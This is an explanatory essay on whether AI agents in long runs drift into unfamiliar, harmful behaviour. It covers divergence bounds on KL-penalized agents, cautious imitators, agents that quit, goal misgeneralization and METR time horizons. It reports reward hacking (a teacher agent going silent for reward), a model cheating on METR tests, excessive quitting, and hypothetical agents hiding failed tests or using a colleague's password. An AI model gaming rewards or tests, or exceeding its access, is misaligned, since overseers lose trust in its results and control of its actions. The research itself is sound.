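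Write $\ell(x)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $x$, known as the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$. Let $U$ be the utility function that the agent optimizes, and let $E$ be an event that happens for the first time after history $h$. Theorem 1 says that for any target $v$ below the highest expected utility achievable from there, some policy $\pi$ exceeds the target and satisfies

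$$D(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < \big[\, d + \ell(U) + \ell(E) + \ell(v\,\xi(h)) \,\big] \ln 2$$

where $D$ is the divergence over the entire rest of the run, however the environment responds. (The four divide by $\log 2$ instead, which gives a looser bound. Their proof yields this one.)

In words, once something unprecedented has happened, an agent can pursue its utility function almost as well as possible while staying close to the imitator. How close depends on four description lengths:

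- $\ell(U)$ is very small if the utility is simply the sum of all rewards.
- $\ell(E)$ is small if the event is easy to describe. The four give the example of an action that is likely to send an email to the White House.
- $\ell(v\,\xi(h))$ is the length of a number that tells the policy's internal search when it has found a good enough plan. One can often shorten it by choosing a slightly different target.
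- $d$ is a constant that covers the code for a search, some probability calculations and a few if-statements.

The bound does not depend on the length of the run, the amount of training data or the character of the people who supplied that data. It also does not show that high utility is harmful. The paper's argument for that is separate and is based on the gap between rewards and what designers want.

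### The proof idea

The proof relies on the fact that data about normal situations cannot rule out a change of behaviour in a new one.

1. Take any hypothesis $\nu$ about how people act. Write a variant $\nu'$ that behaves exactly like $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then switches to the high-utility policy.
2. The variant needs $\Delta$ extra bits, where $\Delta$ is the sum in square brackets above. Its starting weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.
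3. Before $E$, both make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
4. When $E$ happens, the variants of all the hypotheses together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of later actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is never more than $\Delta \ln 2$, and neither is the divergence.

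If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the variants would hold about a millionth of the weight, and switching to the high-utility policy would use up 13.9 nats. A realistic $\Delta$ is probably much larger, since 20 bits is less than three characters of text. But even at 1,000 bits, the total would be 693 nats, an average of 0.0007 nats per token over a million-token run. By comparison, the student and teacher models that Li and colleagues compared differed by 0.10 nats per token.

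Most of the divergence comes from the agent's first strange actions. The imitator assigns them low probability, but then shifts its weight towards hypotheses that predicted them, so it assigns high probability to further strange actions of the same kind. If the limit on divergence covers the whole run, the agent can also behave normally until $E$ happens, using none of the allowed divergence, and then use it all at once.

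### Why more data helps so slowly

As data accumulates, the simplest events have already happened, so new events take longer to describe and $\ell(E)$ rises. To illustrate this, the four researchers compare the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with the simplest one of your second month of life. However, they prove that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than *any* computable function that increases without limit.

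The proof uses a simple event, the arrival of time step $T$. Every step number is new when it arrives, and some large numbers have short descriptions. For instance, there is a power of two between any number and its double, and a program can specify it by its exponent alone. If the imitator's experience grows from a billion steps to a billion billion, the exponent grows from about 30 to about 60, which takes roughly one more bit to write down. By this measure, a billion times as much data raises the safe budget by about 0.7 nats.

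A real network may not react to step counts in this way. The four cite self-driving cars as a practical parallel, because their developers have enormous datasets and still encounter new road conditions all the time.

### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in a real language model, the researchers set up a chat between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, with the same Mixtral model as its base policy. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

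Developers usually apply a fixed penalty per token, but the researchers could not find a setting that worked. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that it ignored the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They ran four experiments with the 10-nat budget, one of which they discarded because its agent had learned too little, and three with the 20-nat budget.

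The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, so that more empty replies fitted into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but they used almost all of it to move towards that behaviour and partly succeeded.

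As in the proof, most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained a few empty lines, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them, so further empty replies added almost nothing to the divergence.

The researchers then trained agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter conversations. With 20 nats they were more frequent, because a larger part of the conversation came after the switch. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent's behaviour over a long run is normal.

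They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can consistently do what the base model would do in about one of every 22,000 conversations. The four doubt that a teacher in even one of 22,000 real conversations would keep saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from real conversations than from the base model that imitates them, as in the counterexample.

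The experiment supports only part of the theory. It showed that a small, early departure from the imitated policy can redirect a language model for the rest of a run. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the experiment did not show that behaviour is simple because it earns a high reward, which the theorem assumes. A chat between a teacher and a student is also not an unprecedented event. The experiment used one scenario and a model that is weak by today's standards, and the resulting behaviour was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

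### Sampling without an optimizer

The theorem combines an imitator that assigns a small probability to strange behaviour with an optimizer that finds and uses that behaviour. Without the optimizer, the strange behaviour stays rare. According to the paper, such simple behaviours are "fairly unlikely to appear when sampling directly from the imitator".

A longer chain doesn't change this, because sampling a whole run from the ideal imitator's weighted average of hypotheses is equivalent to drawing one hypothesis at random, according to its weight, and following it to the end. If the hypotheses that switch after $E$ hold a millionth of the weight, the agent switches in one run out of a million, whether the run continues for ten more steps or ten million. Many different events could trigger a switch, so the total weight of all such hypotheses may be larger, and the theorem sets no upper limit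 on it. But the agent's own sampling does not increase that weight on average.

This also reconciles the theorem with Cohen and Hutter's reassurance about pure imitators. They reject David Krueger's argument that an imitator might learn to act like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones, calling this a "curiously cumbersome model" of the data. The theorem measures that cumbersomeness as $\Delta$ extra bits, which corresponds to a weight of $2^{-\Delta}$. This weight can be small enough to reassure someone who only samples from the imitator and still large enough for an optimizer to exploit.

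The theorem therefore strongly supports pessimism about agents trained on rewards, but not the idea that chaining typical actions is enough by itself to produce unfamiliar behaviour. The rarer the behaviour, the more selection it takes to make it likely. Keeping the best of 1,000 runs, much like quantilizing, would raise the chance of a one-in-a-million switch to at most one in a thousand. Reward training over millions of steps can raise it much more.

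The theorem doesn't show that plain sampling is safe, either. Real networks make copying errors that an ideal imitator wouldn't, and those errors can accumulate over a run. Even a faithful imitator has little evidence about how to act in a situation that no recorded person faced. If it suddenly had unsupervised access to a bank's systems, it might steal, as some people would.

### Replies and later work

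Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, describe the same kind of amplification without an ideal imitator. They assume that training with a KL penalty reaches its mathematical optimum, which is

$$\pi(x) \propto \beta(x)\, e^{R(x)/\lambda}$$

where $R$ is the reward for output $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model produces a bad output once in 10,000 attempts, and an automated judge mistakenly rates bad outputs higher than good ones, by $12\lambda$. Training then multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, so 94% of outputs become bad. Someone who checked 1,000 outputs of the base model beforehand would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing even one.

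In the experiments on clinical notes and flattery, correcting the judge with expert labels on ordinary outputs did not fix the problem. Labelling outputs from a distribution that gives more weight to rare cases helped. This is a reason not to rely on typical behaviour as evidence, but again only when optimization follows.

Other work questions whether a KL penalty is the right tool. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give deliberately low estimates. Agents trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) concludes that the penalty is "not a free defense", because it ties the agent to the base model's mix of good and bad answers. In one experiment, training reduced the share of answers that merely exploited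 the grading, but a stronger penalty removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Forum readers of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected more to the goal of staying close to people. One wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another thought that rewards may extend to new situations better than imitation does, since people can recognize a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This is a real drawback of imitation, but it doesn't rebut the theorem, which is about a reward that is slightly wrong. A third reader suggested checking that an agent's output looks normal in summary as well as token by token. A summary would have immediately revealed the silence in the teacher experiment.

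### An imitator that asks for help

The four propose to replace the base policy with an imitator that declines to act when it is unsure what the person would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed one. It ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight down to that point in the ranking. For every action, it then uses the *lowest* probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives:

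$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in M_\alpha(h)} \nu(a \mid h)$$

where $M_\alpha(h)$ is the set of hypotheses it kept. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

Suppose two hypotheses remain about what the person will do when a package is missing. One gives a probability of 0.6 to installing it and 0.4 to looking for an alternative, and the other gives 0.5 to each. The imitator installs the package with probability 0.5, looks for an alternative with probability 0.4 and asks for help with probability 0.1. In a less familiar situation, one hypothesis might give the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 0.1 and 0.9. The imitator would then take each action with probability 0.1 and ask for help with probability 0.8.

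The imitator takes a minimum instead of an average, which avoids the problem in the proof. A hypothesis that predicts strange behaviour after $E$ can no longer make that behaviour more likely. It can only lead the imitator to ask for help more often.

The guarantee requires that the person's true policy $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the starting weight of $\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\mu$ stays in the set for the entire run. The imitator's probability for any action is then never higher than the person's, so $D(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \ge D(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and it never does anything the person would never do.

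Cohen and colleagues also proved that requests for help become rarer. The sum of the cubes of the request probabilities stays below a fixed limit however long the imitator runs, so the probability can exceed 10% on only a limited number of steps. But the total number of requests can still grow without limit. A request probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem and produce about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

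A simulation illustrated the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which should have called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

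Nobody knows how to use this method with a large language model. The exact version is computationally infeasible, and the four researchers are reluctant to endorse a small collection of networks as a substitute when a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might miss a hypothesis that matters. The method also needs a person on call who can act well in the new situation. If the hypotheses disagree about everything, it can do nothing on its own. The researchers expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

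*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical related method that compares several existing models. The method picks one of $k$ models at random, samples an output from it, and computes each model's probability of producing that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, and nobody needs to know which models those are.

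In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The procedure never returned one of these pictures. It gave no answer to 37% of prompts when limited to one attempt, but answered all of them when allowed four.

Long runs are a problem for this method. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time and, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, not harm from several interactions combined. One could treat a whole run as a single output, but the overlap between language models can shrink exponentially with length, so the procedure would almost always decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues leave its use in agents as an open question.

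### Agents that stop when uncertain

A much simpler approach is to tell an agent that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 tasks in which a language model simulated the tools. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important. For example, one user asked the agent to send their entire Bitcoin balance to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses.

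Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The standard instructions didn't mention stopping. The second set allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. In the Bitcoin example, an agent with the standard instructions sent the money to the first address. With permission to quit, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the strict instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

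Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and the strict instructions raised it by 0.40, while average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The results for individual models varied widely:

| Model | Safety, standard | Safety, strict | Helpfulness, standard | Helpfulness, strict | Quit rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
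| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because the open-weight models rarely quit and became slightly more helpful. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The test also favoured quitting, because every task contained a trap and most models were not very helpful to begin with. On ordinary tasks, an agent that stopped 72% of the time would be nearly useless.

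Plaut, who supervised the study, points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the study lacks an important comparison with instructions to be careful that don't mention quitting. Such instructions might have worked just as well. Also, the traps were gaps in the user's request, which a model can notice by reading it, but an agent that has drifted into an improbable state one typical action at a time may see nothing in its prompt that looks ambiguous.

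Plaut argues that unfamiliar situations are unavoidable and that training can't always settle what to do in them. If a robot learned to make coffee on an empty counter and then finds a vase there, its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is bad. Plaut therefore wants agents to detect when a situation is unfamiliar and then ask for help or do something safe. The method is meant to help train an aligned agent, not to catch a misaligned one, which might avoid asking.

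The hard part is detecting that a situation is new. In CoinRun, a video game, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always was during training. Plaut and collaborators tested the agent on levels with the coin elsewhere and let it hand control to a mentor. Two simple rules worked best, though only moderately well. One was to ask for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other was to ask at random at each step. The random rule worked because an agent that missed the coin kept playing for longer and so was more likely to ask eventually. If pursuing the wrong goal did damage, that would be too late. More sophisticated detectors, including one that used a collection of networks, did no better than choosing at random which levels to ask for help on. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to approximate the pessimistic imitator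 with such a collection.

Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can perform nearly as well as a mentor while asking the mentor for help at a rate that falls towards zero, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The agent needs a reliable way to measure how similar two situations are. Liaw and Plaut proved a related result for an agent without a mentor, which can only choose between its trained policy and a safe fallback. It first tries the trained policy in situations close to familiar ones and avoids trying it in very unfamiliar ones. Their proof assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar, and that each situation arises independently of the ones before it. The second assumption fails in a long run, because the agent's earlier actions largely determine which situations it meets.

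## Whether agents on unfamiliar ground break down or stay competent

An agent that fails to recognize a new situation will keep acting in it. An optimist could argue that it will act incompetently, because networks tend to be least reliable on inputs unlike anything in their training. An agent that has drifted a long way should therefore start making mistakes, lose track of its task and get stuck. Drift would then limit itself, because the further an agent strayed, the less able it would be to carry out any plan, including a dangerous one.

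This is a serious objection because it is compatible with most of the pessimist claim. Long runs may well reach improbable states, but an agent also needs competence to carry out a strategy nobody demonstrated, and distance from training would destroy that competence. In Super Tux Kart, for example, the driver trained to copy a human left the human's line and fell off the track without discovering a new way to race.

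The objection is also wrong to assume that incompetence is harmless, since an incompetent agent can still delete the wrong database. But people usually notice a blundering agent sooner than one that competently works around obstacles, so it matters a great deal whether agents stay competent in unfamiliar situations.

### Skills that carry over when the goal does not

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail when its environment changes. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In *goal misgeneralization*, it keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. The paper formally defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its runs are more probable, on average, under a mixture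 of goal-pursuing agents than under a mixture of policies that optimize nothing.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, the video game in which Plaut later tested requests for help. As in those tests, the coin was always at the far right in training, and the agent generally still ran there when the coin was somewhere else, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. It couldn't have memorized a route, because a program generates the levels. Ten repetitions with different random seeds gave the same result. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Even when only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often.

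A coding agent could go wrong in a similar way. If passing the tests during training always meant fixing the fault, the agent may have learned to aim at passing tests. On a project with weak tests, it would then use all its skill to pass them, whether or not that fixed the fault. Langosco and colleagues consider such failures potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states.

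The experiment shows that an agent can stay competent when its environment differs from training. But the change was small. Only the coin's position was new, and the enemies and obstacles were of familiar kinds. The agents had also learned from rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent trained only by imitation would behave this way.

### A run as a series of chances to fail

Optimists can also argue from arithmetic. If an agent has a chance $e$ of making an error at each step, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then a run of $T$ steps succeeds with probability

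$$(1-e)^T$$

| Chance of an error per step | Success after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | Run length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | about 2 in $10^{44}$ | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 6,930 steps |

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this model in a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, basing each on the tokens before it. If every token has some chance of taking the text away from all correct answers, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong.

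Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from similar assumptions and draw nearly the opposite lesson. The longest run that an agent completes with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln (1-e)}$$

When errors are already rare, a small gain in accuracy per step therefore lets an agent run much longer before it makes a mistake. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, for example, makes the run ten times as long.

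The formula implies that nearly every sufficiently long run will contain an error, but it doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards. The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that one error ruins everything.

Both of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step in one task out of ten and never makes an error in the other nine. Its average error rate is 0.1%, the same as in the middle row of the table, but it completes 90% of runs of either 1,000 or 10,000 steps, whereas the model predicts 37% for 1,000 steps.

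One error usually doesn't ruin a task, because agents can often repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 0.1% of steps and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, only 0.001% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the run length at which success falls to 50% rises from 693 steps to about 69,300. In the same way, recovery keeps an imitator's losses from growing with the square of the run length.

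### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors develop over a long run. They gave language models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

When the models couldn't reason before answering, all but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, got through 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, but the actual rate increased as the runs went on.

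To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounts for some of the decline. Their accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

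A likely explanation is that these models learned to continue text with whatever is most probable, and the most probable continuation of a list of wrong answers is another wrong answer. The silent teacher in the KL-penalty experiment exploited the same tendency, since a few empty replies made further ones likely. In LeCun's model, self-conditioning would change nothing, because the first error has already ruined the run. But self-conditioning matters a lot for an agent that could otherwise recover. It supports the objection, because an agent that has gone wrong becomes less capable of doing anything well.

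But self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen models that reason at length before they answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers in the history were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a probable continuation, and that it may also have helped that their earlier reasoning wasn't in the prompt, so they worked out each turn afresh. Telling a model to check its previous total didn't reliably reduce self-conditioning, but showing it only the most recent turns helped.

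Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly could do no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. For GPT-5, that corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

The reasoning models stayed accurate even with a strange history in which every earlier answer was wrong. This is evidence against the objection that agents break down in unfamiliar situations, although the task itself, adding two numbers, was still familiar. The evidence from realistic tasks is less encouraging. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning was involved in 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks.

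### Sudden breakdowns in long runs

In Vending-Bench, a test that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in early 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. None of these decisions is difficult, but a single run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that ended in a "meltdown", a loop from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear connection with when the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, filled up.

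Most runs went fairly well and a few collapsed, whereas steadily accumulating errors would have produced a gradual decline. The collapsed runs fit the objection, because an agent that can no longer run a vending machine is unlikely to carry out an elaborate plan. The successful runs count against it, because they show that an agent can stay competent through millions of tokens of its own output.

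Other work in the survey also suggests that failures cluster. *TRAJEVAL* divided 16,758 recorded coding runs into comparable stages and found that capable models often located the right part of the code but failed at the next stage. *Strained Coherence* detected signs of trouble in coding agents' runs before the runs failed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse.

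If failures occur mainly at certain difficult points, an agent that gets past them may continue competently for a very long time. So a developer can't count on the length of a task alone to stop an agent that is doing something unwanted.

Chen and colleagues also describe a failure that resembles the CoinRun result more than the vending-machine meltdowns. When a prompt becomes too long, many programs replace its older parts with a summary. According to *Governance Decay*, one of the papers they survey, these summaries can drop safety rules the agent received at the start, because the rules had not yet come up in the work. Suppose a user tells an agent never to restart the main server, and a summary written 300 steps later omits this rule. The agent can still restart the server, but its prompt no longer includes the instruction not to.

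Newer agents can work for much longer on a single project. Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, and the resulting system booted on a laptop. One successful demonstration doesn't show how often such projects fail, and because the work was divided, no subagent had to keep track of all eight days. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents inevitably fall apart in long runs.

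### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent might keep working for days and still fail in such random ways that no failure amounted to a plan. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure this when they divided models' errors into bias and variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. Its error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, and mostly variance if it picks a different wrong answer almost every time. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

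The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, and the tasks included difficult science questions and SWE-bench software problems. Errors became more incoherent as attempts got longer, possibly because harder questions take longer to answer. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

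The effect of model size on consistency depended on how hard the questions were. On easy general-knowledge questions, the larger Qwen models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' errors. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks became larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

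Combining several attempts makes a model more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried. An agent usually can't combine repeated actions this way, because it can't return the world to its original state after each attempt.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that this technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. It measures variance as a share of total error, so a far more reliable model can score as much more incoherent. For example, a model with a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, scores 25%, while a model with a total error of 0.02, of which 0.015 is variance, scores 75%. In the discussion of the post, members of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and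 that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. They later revised their blog post but stood by the finding that longer tasks produce more incoherent errors.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments can justify more, so the result could reflect the questions and not the models. This seems plausible for multiple-choice questions, but it is less clear that it explains the similar result for coding, where Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each solution passed.

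The study compares separate runs, which is what matters most for the pessimist claim. The team acknowledged that they had not measured whether the errors within one run fit together. Suppose an agent gets into an unusual situation in three runs. In one it competently hides a failed test, in another it competently copies a database to an outside server, and in the third it gives up. The differences between the runs look like variance, but two of the runs contain an effective and unwanted plan. The study does suggest that an agent won't pursue the same wrong goal every time, which would make it harder for many copies to work towards a shared one.

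Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion in another way. They believe their tasks rewarded what people actually wanted. Where the training objective itself is wrong, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve.

### How long a task agents can complete

The models in these studies date mostly from 2025, and agents have become much better at long tasks since then. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the standard measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task and not how long the model works. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these estimates:

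| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (plausible range 5 to 66) |

By May 2026 the figure had reached about 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR could not measure much further because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

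METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

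The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026, on LessWrong) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

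Even so, the growth from 30 seconds to 16 hours is a factor of about 1,900. In the simple model, this means that uncorrected errors per hour of human work fell by about the same factor. LeCun's arithmetic was right, but the error rate was not a fixed property of models that write one token at a time. This makes any objection that relies on long chains failing by themselves much weaker.

The measurements do leave room for frequent failure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that success half the time is a low standard. In the simple model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take people up to about 14 minutes. Results from ordinary work are also more modest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure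 and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard the group sets for its employees.

More importantly for the pessimist claim, a long task isn't necessarily unfamiliar. Most of METR's tasks involve software, which models practise extensively, and programs can check the results. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself acknowledges that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. The horizons therefore show that agents can stay competent over many steps when they can see and undo their errors. They are much weaker evidence about agents in improbable states, or in situations where a mistake can't be undone.

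### When an agent can be far from its training and still effective

A situation can be unlikely to come up in training as a whole and still consist of parts that an agent handles well. Training might almost never have produced the particular combination of damage on the half-broken machine from the README task, but reading error messages, searching for files and editing settings work there much as they do elsewhere. The kart near the edge of the track was different because the view itself was unfamiliar.

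An agent can therefore be effective far from its training if its skills are general enough. Recent models seem increasingly to have such skills. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6%. According to Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the improvement extends to robotics tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. Training may still have included a lot of related material, such as descriptions of robots and code for controlling them, so these tasks are probably closer to unseen states than to improbable ones. The results still show that a network can be competent well beyond the tasks it practised.

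To carry out a plan with hundreds of steps, an agent needs general skills and feedback that is still accurate in the new situation. Without that feedback, it will build on errors without noticing them. The errors it misses have to be rare or easy to undo later. Its actions also need a common direction, which can come from an instruction in the prompt or a learned tendency such as running to the right.

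A series of typical actions can lead an agent into an unfamiliar state, but it doesn't give the agent the general skills or feedback that help it stay competent there. The skills come from training, and for current agents much of that training uses rewards. The feedback comes from the environment.

Suppose the agent on the half-broken machine has to restore the network connection. The commands are ordinary, it can test the connection after every attempt, and the instruction stays in its prompt. If the only fix that works requires a password that a colleague left in a configuration file, the agent has the skills to find the file and log in.

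## What recorded agent runs show

Agents have already done things much like logging in with a colleague's password, and researchers, companies and newspapers have described some of these runs. A bad ending isn't enough to make a run evidence for the pessimist claim. Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Was each step ordinary in the situation where the agent took it?
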